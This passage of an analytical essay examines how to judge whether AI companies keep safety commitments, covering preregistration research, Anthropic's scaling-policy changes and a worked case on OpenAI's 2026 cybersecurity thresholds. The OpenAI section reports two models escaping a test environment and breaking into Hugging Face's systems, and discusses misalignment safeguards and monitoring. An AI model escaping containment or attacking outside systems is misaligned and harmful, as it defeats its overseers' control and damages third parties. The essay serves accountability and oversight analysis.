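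GAO turned down other requests. The Defense Department wanted it to report that 71% of authorised Iraqi personnel were in the field at any given time, not 65%. GAO kept the lower figure because it came from a published Defense Department source and GAO had no documentation for the new one. The State Department wanted a better rating for the benchmark on elections because Iraq had set up its electoral commission. GAO agreed about the commission but kept the rating "not met" because Iraq had not completed the benchmark's other three parts. It printed both departments' comments with its responses.

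GAO's practice suggests a rule for AI companies. A verdict can change because of new evidence, but not because of a new argument about what the question meant, unless that argument exposes a mistake in the criteria. If it does, the judge should openly acknowledge the mistake.

A right of reply can favour companies with the staff to use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average was 40. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored above average. This may be because open companies are more willing to write such reports. Or it may be because companies that write them turn up information that outside researchers would have missed. If so, some low scorers may have lost points because nobody found the relevant facts. A judge can make this visible by recording whether the company or the researchers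 supplied the evidence for each score.

Other companies don't reply at all. The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded them on 37 indicators, largely from public information, supplemented by a company survey. Five companies completed the survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

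The index gives all nine companies, including the four that ignored the survey, a letter grade in each of six areas. It puts survey responses in a separate row below the grades, which is good because readers can see who chose not to take part without having to guess how much of a grade is a punishment for it. But a letter scale has no grade for "no answer". Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, meaning their plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe. Since only four companies ignored the survey, at least two of those six had answered it, so an F doesn't always mean that a company didn't respond. For the others, readers may not be able to tell whether the plan was bad or the reviewers never saw it.

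The survey doesn't seem to be persuading the companies that stay out to join. Five of eight companies took part in the previous edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

### Bets and prediction markets as judges

People who disagree about a company can also bet on what it will do. In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if a stated event happens, and the share price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Betting helps the person asking the question because people about to risk money tend to ask what its words mean.

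Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pausing if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear and predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would eventually force one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, created a prediction market on whether that would happen. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported a price of about 0% in April 2026, after Anthropic had dropped the commitment in a new version of the policy.

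The market was about whether Anthropic's commitments would force a pause, so a price near zero doesn't show whether the company kept them. A company can avoid a pause by having its safeguards ready every time, which would mean keeping the promise. It can also pass the threshold without them and carry on, or rewrite the policy first. Mowshowitz does think that Anthropic broke important promises. Hubinger maintained that he had only meant that the policy showed clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

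A market could test the promise more directly with a conditional question: "If a model passes the threshold in the policy dated 1 March before the required safeguards are in place, will the company pause training within 30 days?" If no model passes the threshold by the closing date, bettors get their money back, which corresponds to a verdict of "not yet triggered". Including the policy's date prevents a later revision from changing the question.

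On some sites, the person who wrote the question also decides who won, even if that person has strong views about the company. Mowshowitz became this kind of judge when he promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Few commentators commit even that far, but he would have to decide after the pause how long and how costly it needed to be.

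A betting market can have vague rules even when large sums are at stake. In 2025, trading on the Polymarket site passed $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers that many news outlets called a suit, but the rules didn't define the word. Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, and they decided on "no". Token holders can also bet on the questions they decide, so traders who had lost money had reason to doubt the result even if the voters were honest. The rules of a market on an AI company's promise would need to define every word as open to dispute as "suit" before trading opened, and to name a judge who had no money on the outcome.

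## Registering the criteria and recording changes to them

If the only copy of the criteria is on the asker's computer, everyone else has to trust that the asker hasn't changed them since the reply arrived. Researchers in medicine and psychology have registered their study plans for years, and others have studied the effects.

### A copy that nobody can quietly change

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, looked up the plans behind 38 preregistered psychology studies. They used six tests of whether a reader could be sure of finding the original plan, and the same tests suit answer criteria:

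| The copy should be | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Permanent | The page disappears when the asker changes jobs |
| Read-only | Ten working days turn into eight |
| Time-stamped | Nobody can tell whether the criteria came before the reply |
| Public | Only the asker's friends can compare the verdict with the criteria |
| Unambiguous | Two drafts exist, and the asker cites whichever one suits |
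| Held by a third party | The asker can alter the date as well as the text |

The asker's own website fails the last test and usually the second. A public research registry such as OSF, which nearly all of these psychologists used, can pass all six, but only if the asker files one final version. Four of the 38 plans failed because readers couldn't tell which document was final. In one case, the link led to a project page that the researchers had never frozen.

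The asker should also save the full text of the company's promise, including the footnotes, in a public web archive, because the company controls the page it is on. The question should name that saved version. Some companies record changes themselves. Anthropic (2026) lists every version of its safety framework since 2023 and provides marked-up comparisons for several of them. The company could still take the list down, so an independent copy is worth the few minutes it takes to make.

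Criteria sometimes have to change, and a log keeps the changes visible. Each entry should give the date, the old and new wording, and the reason for the change. It should also record what the person making the change already knew about the company's conduct, since someone who didn't know the facts can't have tailored the change to fit them.

### When to keep part of the criteria secret

Publishing criteria early usually does no harm, since a company that reads "ten working days" can arrange ten working days. It does harm when the criteria reveal which items will be spot-checked. Suppose the invented company promises outside testing for all 20 of its models, and the asker plans to request the tester's statement for three of them. A company that knows which three can test those and skip the other 17. If it doesn't know, and has tested only half its models, the chance that all three have been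 tested is (10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18), or about 11%.

The asker can publish the standard but hide the names of the three models behind a *cryptographic hash*. This is a string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. With the widely used SHA-256 method the string is 64 characters long, whatever the length of the file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct a second file that gives the same one. The asker can use it like this:

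1. Write the three names in a file, add a long random string, and save it.
2. Calculate the hash, publish it with the rest of the criteria, and include it in the letter to the company.
3. After the company's deadline for finishing its tests, publish the file. Anyone can run the program on it and check that the hash matches.

The random string is needed because there are only 1,140 ways to choose three models from 20. Without it, the company could hash every possible list in a moment and see which one matched.

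An asker can also cheat with hashes, by publishing several and later revealing only the file whose criteria give the preferred result. The letter should therefore contain one hash and state that no others exist for this question. A hash also can't show what the asker knew when writing the file.

### Showing the criteria to the company first

An asker who shows the company a draft of the criteria before registering them may learn that a contract forbids the tester from publishing anything, or that the model has a different name inside the company. Sharing the draft also makes it harder for the company to reinterpret its promise later.

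A company that sees the draft criteria and already knows what it did may lobby for criteria that fit its conduct. If the tester spent eight days on the model, for example, the company is likely to favor a threshold of eight days. Whenever the company proposes a change, the asker can ask whether the conduct in question has already happened and what the company knows about it. The company might also rewrite its promise after seeing the draft, so the asker should archive the promise before sending it. Two weeks for comments seems enough, and the asker can publish the comments beside the final criteria.

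Claesen and colleagues give some idea of how much such a consultation might change, although they showed researchers the assessments rather than the criteria. They wrote to each paper's corresponding author, and 19 of the 23 responded. The comments led them to change 14 of 162 assessments (9%), 11 in the researchers' favour and three against. The two sides still disagreed about eight assessments. The consultation corrected some mistakes, such as a misread rule about when to stop recruiting participants, but did not overturn the overall result.

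### Registration and results in science

A medical trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other *outcomes*. Researchers who can choose the main outcome after seeing the data are like a company that can choose among ten readings of its promise. Registration is supposed to prevent this by making researchers name the *primary outcome* in advance.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Every trial in the later group, but none in the earlier one, was registered before publication.

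In twelve of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure that they hadn't named as primary. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if the researchers had been free to make that measure primary afterwards, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

However, as Kaplan and Irvin state, the comparison can't show that registration caused the drop. Because every trial after the dividing line had registered and none before it had, anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. They found that placebo use had hardly changed, which rules out one explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add, and the NHLBI had become more directly involved in running the trials.

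Another problem is that they counted a trial as preregistered if its researchers registered it before publishing the results, even if the trial had already begun. Twelve of the 25 later trials on their list first received funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry, so they can't have been registered before they started. Their researchers may well have fixed the primary outcome in an unpublished plan, but if so, the public registry deserves less of the credit.

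Psychology has a stricter arrangement, the *registered report*. A journal reviews the research plan before the researchers collect their data, and promises to publish the study whatever the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports supported the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 96% of ordinary psychology papers (cited in van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, *Preregistration in practice*, 2023).

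The two groups differed in other ways, though. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* reported, in an earlier version of the analysis, that 42 of 68 registered reports repeated previous studies, while none of the 142 ordinary papers did. People often repeat a study because they doubt it. Among the 26 registered reports that tested something new, 54% found support, still far below the 96% for ordinary papers, but the sample is small. Researchers also choose the format themselves, and those who expect a negative result have more reason to want a guarantee of publication. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports to two standard papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses among the registered reports, but could not establish the cause either. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt,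 2026) describes how parapsychologists used a forerunner of registered reports long before mainstream psychologists did, and cites research showing that these reports also contained fewer significant results.

Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers file a plan but no journal has to review it first, has a less impressive record. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did tend to have larger samples, with a median of 216 people instead of 116, and more of them included a calculation of the sample size needed (55% compared with 23%). But the comparison gave no convincing evidence that filing a plan had stopped researchers from fitting their hypotheses or analyses to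 the data.

The difference between 44% and 69% has several possible explanations. Registered reports also prevent journals from rejecting negative results, and Scheel counted one hypothesis per paper, whereas van den Akker and colleagues counted them all. Still, in registered reports someone other than the researcher critiques the plan before the study begins. An asker can easily get the same benefit by having a colleague, preferably one who likes the company, look for loopholes in the criteria before they are registered.

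### Registration does not enforce itself

In late 2015, a team at Oxford tested what happens when researchers depart from a registered plan and someone points it out. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They compared each article's outcomes with those planned before the trial began, and counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change.

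Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial.

All five journals were listed as endorsing the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which require researchers to declare such changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none of the 31 letters they received. Only one of the 58 trials got a formal correction to its outcomes.

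Some of the journals' explanations resemble corporate non-answers. The *New England Journal* wrote that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. It also cited lack of space, although its articles included 63 undeclared new outcomes. It added that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan, which took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial.

The researchers who had run the trials were more willing to engage. Goldacre and colleagues report in a companion paper that 20 teams replied to the 23 published letters. Several changed the subject. One pointed out that its members had devoted almost a decade to the trial, and another regretted the focus on "negative aspects". Goldacre says nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements, but his team was judging its own critics, so it matters that it published its working for every trial. It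 knew of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had identified.

The researchers on one trial replied that they had fixed their outcomes before *unblinding*, the point at which they could see which patients had received which drug. Goldacre and colleagues object that the guidelines require researchers to declare any change made after the trial starts, and that this trial had several conflicting sets of outcomes on record. Both objections are fair, but the reply deserved more sympathy than it got, because a change made before anyone could see the results is much less worrying than one made afterwards. A log that records what people knew when they made each change would show readers which kind it was.

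Psychologists did no better at first. Claesen and colleagues could compare the plan with the published article for 27 of their 38 studies, all from a journal that gave preregistered papers a badge. Twenty-four of the 27 departed from the plan in at least one way that the article didn't fully disclose. Two followed the plan completely, and one disclosed all its changes. Many of the changes were probably harmless. In one study that disclosed the change, the researchers had recruited 81 children instead of 80. But a reader who saw the badge would have assumed that the studies with undisclosed changes had followed their plans. These were early attempts at preregistration, so practice may have improved since.

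Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation when a plan was too vague to show whether the researchers had departed from it, which gave vague plans an unfair advantage in this comparison. If an asker registers "meaningful external testing" as the criterion, a departure will be just as hard to detect, because almost any later verdict will be consistent with it.

Detailed registration forms help limit the choices researchers can make after seeing the data, up to a point. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) compared 53 plans written on a form that asked 26 specific questions to 53 written on a form that gave little guidance. They scored each plan on how well it limited 29 such choices, including which participants to exclude. If one plan were drawn at random from each group, the one on the detailed form would be stricter about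 75% of the time. However, the researchers who wrote the plans weren't randomly assigned to a form. Those using the detailed form were entering a competition with $1,000 prizes, and a reviewer checked that they had answered every question.

Both forms left some choices open. When two people independently counted the hypotheses in the same plan, they agreed only 14% of the time, which suggests that many plans didn't clearly state what they were testing. An asker can avoid this by numbering the questions. Bakker and colleagues gave their top score only to plans that explicitly ruled out alternatives, for example by saying "we will only use" a particular method. For the invented company, "Only a dated statement from the tester counts as evidence" leaves less room for argument than the same sentence without "only".

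### A paper on rigour that misdescribed its own plan

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by John Protzko and colleagues on whether careful methods, including preregistration, make social science findings easier to replicate. According to a news story reposted as *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, the paper reported a replication rate of 86% for 16 findings, well above the 30% to 70% in earlier work. The Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration, presented the paper as a sign that high rigour was possible even in studying complex social behaviour.

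Bak-Coleman and Devezer then compared the paper with the project's records. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they pointed out that the project had originally set out to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink, not to study replicability. The team also hadn't preregistered the analyses of replicability, although it said in the paper that it had.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months (Jessica, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the team had selected outcomes and analyses "with knowledge of the data". The authors agreed to the retraction because they had wrongly stated that the whole project was preregistered, but they disputed the journal's other concerns.

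Prominent advocates of preregistration worked on the paper, so ignorance of the method can't explain the mistake. A large project can easily have a registered plan for many of its parts but none for the claim in its title. Someone could likewise register criteria for five questions about a company and then publish a verdict on a sixth. Each published verdict should therefore link to the registered criteria for that exact question, so readers can tell if there aren't any.

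### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

AI companies also change their own standards. Anthropic's safety framework sets levels of protection called AI Safety Levels. In 2025 the third, ASL-3, included a security standard meant to prevent the theft of the weights of models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves the standard had to protect against. On 22 May it launched Claude Opus 4 and put ASL-3 into effect for the first time.

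| | What the standard did not have to stop |
|---|---|
| Before 14 May 2025 | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" were the only insiders explicitly excluded |
| From 14 May 2025 | All sophisticated insiders, and all state-compromised insiders |

A *state-compromised insider* is an employee who works for a foreign government or acts under pressure from one. The standard's old wording seemed to cover a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model for private reasons, but the new wording did not.

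The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason. The danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk. The standard also applied to models that could automate AI research, where the main worry was sabotage by the AI itself.

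This may be right, but it assumes that a thief wouldn't post the stolen model online, where large numbers of people could use it without safeguards. The changelog doesn't mention any new evidence. Anthropic had already revised the list of attackers that the standard covered in October 2024, and could have made the same argument then. It made this change eight days before the standard took effect, so readers may suspect that it had found it couldn't meet the old version in time, though the changelog neither confirms this nor rules it out.

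Anthropic recorded the change properly by publishing the new version with the changes marked and giving the old scope, the new scope and its reason. Without that record, outsiders would have struggled to notice a change to a footnote. But its update page calls the change a "minor revision", and a reader who trusted that label might not have looked further.

### Clarification or alteration?

Companies and askers who change the wording will usually call the change a clarification. To test this, the judge lists the facts already known and reaches a verdict on them under the old wording, then under the new. If the verdicts are the same, the change is a clarification and only needs an entry in the log. If they differ, it is an alteration, so the old verdict stands for past conduct and the new wording applies only to what the company does afterwards.

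| Change proposed after the reply | Known facts | Old verdict | New verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two testers' hours can be added together to make a working day | One tester worked seven hours on each of ten days | Kept | Kept | Clarification |
| Eight working days are enough | The institute tested for eight days | Partly kept | Kept | Alteration in the company's favour |
| The institute must publish its full report | It tested for six weeks and published a summary | Kept | Broken | Alteration against the company |

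A change to the criteria can be an improvement. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months because rushed evaluations were worse. The evaluations would have been on time if the new limit had applied retroactively, but Anthropic reported the lapse under the old limit and applied the new one only to future evaluations. Changes should be made this way, although it is still uncomfortable to see a company relax a rule it has just broken.

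"Known" has to include what the company knows, or it could alter its promise freely by keeping the facts to itself. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's security would have stopped a sophisticated insider. If it wouldn't have, the May 2025 amendment made a broken promise count as kept; otherwise, the amendment reversed nothing. An asker could settle this by getting Anthropic to answer one question: "On 22 May 2025, did Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 meet the ASL-3 Security Standard as worded on 31 March 2025?" Until Anthropic answers, it is safer to treat the amendment as an alteration, because the company was in a position to know the facts and outsiders weren't.

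Labels for how substantive a change is are little help in judging it. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote on its update page that a new definition did not significantly change the policy's substance, but wrote in the policy's changelog that it involved "some substantive changes".

The test gives no result when the old wording was too ambiguous to produce a verdict. Suppose the criteria never said whether a preview for 500 customers counts as a public launch, and the testing finished between the preview and the general release. The two readings now give opposite verdicts, and everyone involved knows which reading gives which. The asker can show the original promise and the criteria, but not the reply, to someone who hasn't followed the dispute and ask which reading is more natural. If that person can't choose, the verdict is "no answer", and the asker should register a better question before the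 next launch.

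## A worked case: OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that might have triggered a clause in its safety framework. The company said at the time that the clause was ambiguous and didn't apply. In July two of its models broke into another company's systems, and critics asked whether those models had crossed the framework's highest threshold. The framework dates from April 2025, so anyone can compare what OpenAI said in 2026 with what it had promised.

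### What the framework promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds for each:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove the bottlenecks that limit cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | *Either* build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened and critical real-world systems without human help, *or* devise and carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a high-level goal |
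| What OpenAI has to do | Protect the model with strong security, have safeguards against misuse for outside release, have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and contribute to cyberdefence | "Halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security that a Critical model needs |

A *zero-day* exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A *hardened* system is a system that its owner has strengthened against attack, though the framework doesn't define how much strengthening is enough. Safeguards against misuse stop people from doing harm with a model, while safeguards against *misalignment* stop the model from doing harm that nobody asked for, such as escaping OpenAI's controls.

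Between the thresholds and the safeguards, the framework has a column that describes the risks. For High cybersecurity, one of the risks is that a model that also has a "Long-range Autonomy capability" could get past OpenAI's technical controls and leave the company unable to track other dangers. *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a person directing them. The safeguards column doesn't mention long-range autonomy.

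### From February to September

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (its version of a model card) reported that the company was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it couldn't rule this out because the model had passed all three tests that the company uses as warning signs.

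In a note in the card, OpenAI also said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI meant that a High model needed misalignment safeguards before large numbers of staff used it only if the model also had long-range autonomy, but the wording could be read as requiring them for every High model. In the same part of the card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not be adequate for a *Safeguards Report*, the document in which the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

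The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which California law now requires it to follow. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. OpenAI replied that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group that reviews models under the framework, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

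The July breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable research model. During internal tests of their hacking ability, the two models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July. Four days later, Nolan (2026) reported that several critics thought the models had reached the Critical threshold. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's specific questions, but promised to publish a technical report after its review.

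On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach, was Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were ready, as the framework requires. By 18 August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published the promised technical report on 26 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release.

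### How good is OpenAI's reading?

OpenAI's reading of the clause has more support than the company offered in February, although the critics' reading looks right at first sight. The safeguards column uses the word "Require", and the only condition it attaches to the misalignment safeguards is large-scale internal deployment.

The column's full heading is "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the column beside it. The only risk there that involves a misaligned model is the one beginning "In conjunction with". If a model lacks long-range autonomy, that risk doesn't arise and the misalignment safeguard serves no purpose. In a later table in the framework, OpenAI also says that a model with long-range autonomy may need a misalignment safeguards report if it is High or Critical in any area. For cybersecurity, that provision would be largely redundant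 if High alone already required the safeguards.

The best evidence that the ambiguity is real comes from a critic of OpenAI. Zach Stein-Perlman's post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written the day the framework came out, says that High cybersecurity "probably" requires misalignment safeguards. A footnote adds that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy. The post also calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so Stein-Perlman wasn't trying to excuse the company, and he couldn't have known that the clause would matter ten months later.

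However, the framework's appendix on misalignment supports the critics' reading over OpenAI's. It lists five claims that a Safeguards Report can use, alone or together, to show that the risk is low enough. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, which OpenAI can support with tests of long-range autonomy. If only models with long-range autonomy needed these safeguards, no model that needed them could use this claim. The claim makes sense on the critics' reading, because every High model needs a report and a model without autonomy can pass easily.

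This makes the critics' reading somewhat more natural, but not enough to rule out the other. The choice also matters less than the argument in February suggested. A lack of long-range autonomy would have satisfied the requirement on one reading and removed it on the other, so OpenAI needed good evidence of that lack in either case.

### Were the misalignment safeguards in place?

Anyone who drafts criteria for this dispute in December 2026 already knows what OpenAI did and said. Using only the April 2025 text gives some protection against hindsight, because that text was public before the events, but the drafter still chooses which passages to rely on. The question could be: "By 5 February 2026, had OpenAI shown that its safeguards for large-scale internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex met the High standard against misalignment in its framework of 15 April 2025?"

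The verdicts would be:

- **Kept:** OpenAI had a Safeguards Report that covered misalignment, and its Safety Advisory Group had found the safeguards sufficient. The report could rely on tests showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy.
- **Not yet triggered:** On OpenAI's reading only, tests of long-range autonomy showed that the model lacked it.
- **Broken:** The requirement applied, and OpenAI's own records or statements show that it hadn't met it.
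- **No answer:** Anything else.

The verdict is "broken" on the critics' reading. OpenAI concedes in the system card that the monitoring wasn't adequate for such a report, and it has argued in its defense that it didn't need the safeguards, not that it had them. If OpenAI produced an internal report written before the release, the verdict would have to change.

OpenAI could have argued that starting work on safeguards was enough, though it doesn't seem to have done so. It had only failed to rule out High, and the framework says that if a model merely appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will "start to work on safeguards". The card describes plenty of work in progress. But it also says that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards", so OpenAI had accepted the stricter rule.

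On OpenAI's reading, the verdict is "no answer" because the evidence about autonomy is mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI writes in the card that the model's performance suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model solved none of the challenges in one multi-stage attack test by the security company Irregular.

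A judge who wants a single verdict can combine the readings. Suppose the judge puts the chance that the critics read the clause correctly at 60%, and the chance that the model had long-range autonomy at 30%. The chance that OpenAI fell short is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%. This is below the 90% certainty suggested earlier for "broken", so the verdict is "no answer". If the autonomy estimate stayed at 30%, the judge would have to be about 86% sure of the critics' reading to reach "broken".

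The default assumption under uncertainty matters as much as the wording here. OpenAI treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out. It had no robust test that could rule out long-range autonomy either, but it treated the model as lacking that ability. If it had applied the same caution to both, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the wording.

By July the argument about autonomy was much weaker, because the models in the breach had worked for days without human direction. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. But the phrase "large-scale internal deployment" may still protect OpenAI, because only a small number of staff used the research model and the breach happened during tests. According to the technical report, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather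 than on research. A company could therefore satisfy the clause while monitoring its most dangerous experiments less closely.

### Were the July models Critical?

The question here is: "In July 2026, did either model that broke into Hugging Face meet at least one of the two tests for Critical cybersecurity in the framework of 15 April 2025?" A "yes" needs evidence for every element of one test, and a "no" needs evidence that each test failed on at least one element. OpenAI's own publications supply most of what outsiders know:

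| Test | Element | Public evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Working zero-day exploits, without human help | The technical report describes several | Yes |
| Exploits | "Of all severity levels" | The report doesn't rate the exploits by severity | Unclear |
| Exploits | Many hardened and critical real-world systems | The models attacked systems at a handful of organisations | Doubtful |
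| Attacks | Devised and carried out from start to finish | One instance of the research model was responsible for the main chain of attacks on Hugging Face | Yes |
| Attacks | Novel strategy | The models used new zero-days, which the framework gives as an example of novelty | Yes |
| Attacks | "Hardened targets" | The report says that the incident showed agents can attack "hardened production environments" | Yes, if OpenAI meant the word as the framework does |
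| Attacks | Given only a high-level goal | The models had test problems to solve, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face | Probably |

OpenAI also stresses that the models ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. That matters for judging the danger to the public, but not for this question. The framework measures what a model can do when it hardly ever refuses, so removing the refusals is part of a proper test.

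The research model probably met the attack test. The main doubt is whether its targets were "hardened", as the framework's Critical threshold puts it, or only "reasonably hardened", as the High threshold does. That wording is much of the difference between the two thresholds. The agents also used login credentials that people had accidentally left in public, which makes it harder to judge how strong the defences were. OpenAI's report calls the environments hardened, without "reasonably", but in a passage advising other companies, and the writer may not have had the framework's scale in mind.

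Adding a criterion now that accepts the company's own description of the target would settle the matter only by fitting the criteria to the result, because the drafter already knows which word OpenAI used. The safer formal verdict is therefore "no answer", with a note that the evidence leans towards yes for the research model. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model played a smaller part and sometimes repeated what the research model had worked out.

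A "yes" would not by itself show that OpenAI broke its promise to halt. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, five days after finding evidence that its agents were involved. But the framework also requires sufficient safeguards while a Critical model is under development. If this model was Critical, the breach is strong evidence that OpenAI lacked them, since the test environment was supposed to be isolated and wasn't, as the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained in a multistate letter to the company.

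### What OpenAI's statements answered

With the criteria written down, it is fairly easy to classify what OpenAI said:

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Question | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | The system card says that the safeguards are needed only with long-range autonomy | Safeguards | An answer that depends on a disputed reading, with a frank admission that a robust test is missing |
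| Reported 10 February | The model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy | Safeguards | Answers a nearby question, because failing to show an ability in proxy tests isn't the same as lacking it |
| Reported 25 July | A technical report will follow | Critical | Promise of a later report |
| 28 July | OpenAI will review the matter under the framework | Critical | Promise of a later review |
| 7 August | Previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were assessed as High | Critical | Half-answer: a no for GPT-5.6 Sol, and nothing specific about the research model |
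| 26 August | The technical report | Critical | No answer |
| 1 September | Astra is "the first model we are designating at this level" | Critical | Implied no: OpenAI hadn't designated either July model as Critical |

The 38-page technical report gives a detailed timeline and admits that OpenAI could have responded earlier to some warning signs. But it never states whether either model was High or Critical, and it mentions the Preparedness Framework only once, when explaining what the Safety Advisory Group does. It says that the investigation went through OpenAI's safety governance processes, but not what OpenAI concluded about the thresholds.

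OpenAI delivered the report of its "learnings" that it had promised. But Nolan had asked about a threshold, and the company's response could easily have led readers to expect the report to address it. If the critics had replied at once that only a stated level for each model would count as an answer, OpenAI would have had a month to include one sentence stating those levels or explain why it wouldn't.

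The September statement comes closest to an answer, but it covers only what OpenAI has *designated*. The company may have assessed the research model and found it below Critical, or shut it down without assessing it. The framework is partly responsible for this confusion because it describes thresholds as things a model can do but leaves the decision to "holistic judgment" inside OpenAI. An asker should ask separately whether the company made a decision about the model and whether the evidence meets the threshold.

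### The August pause

OpenAI deserves credit for what it did about Astra. It concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical and told the public the next day, although the framework promises disclosures only for major deployments. It also restricted work on the model without waiting for a firm finding.

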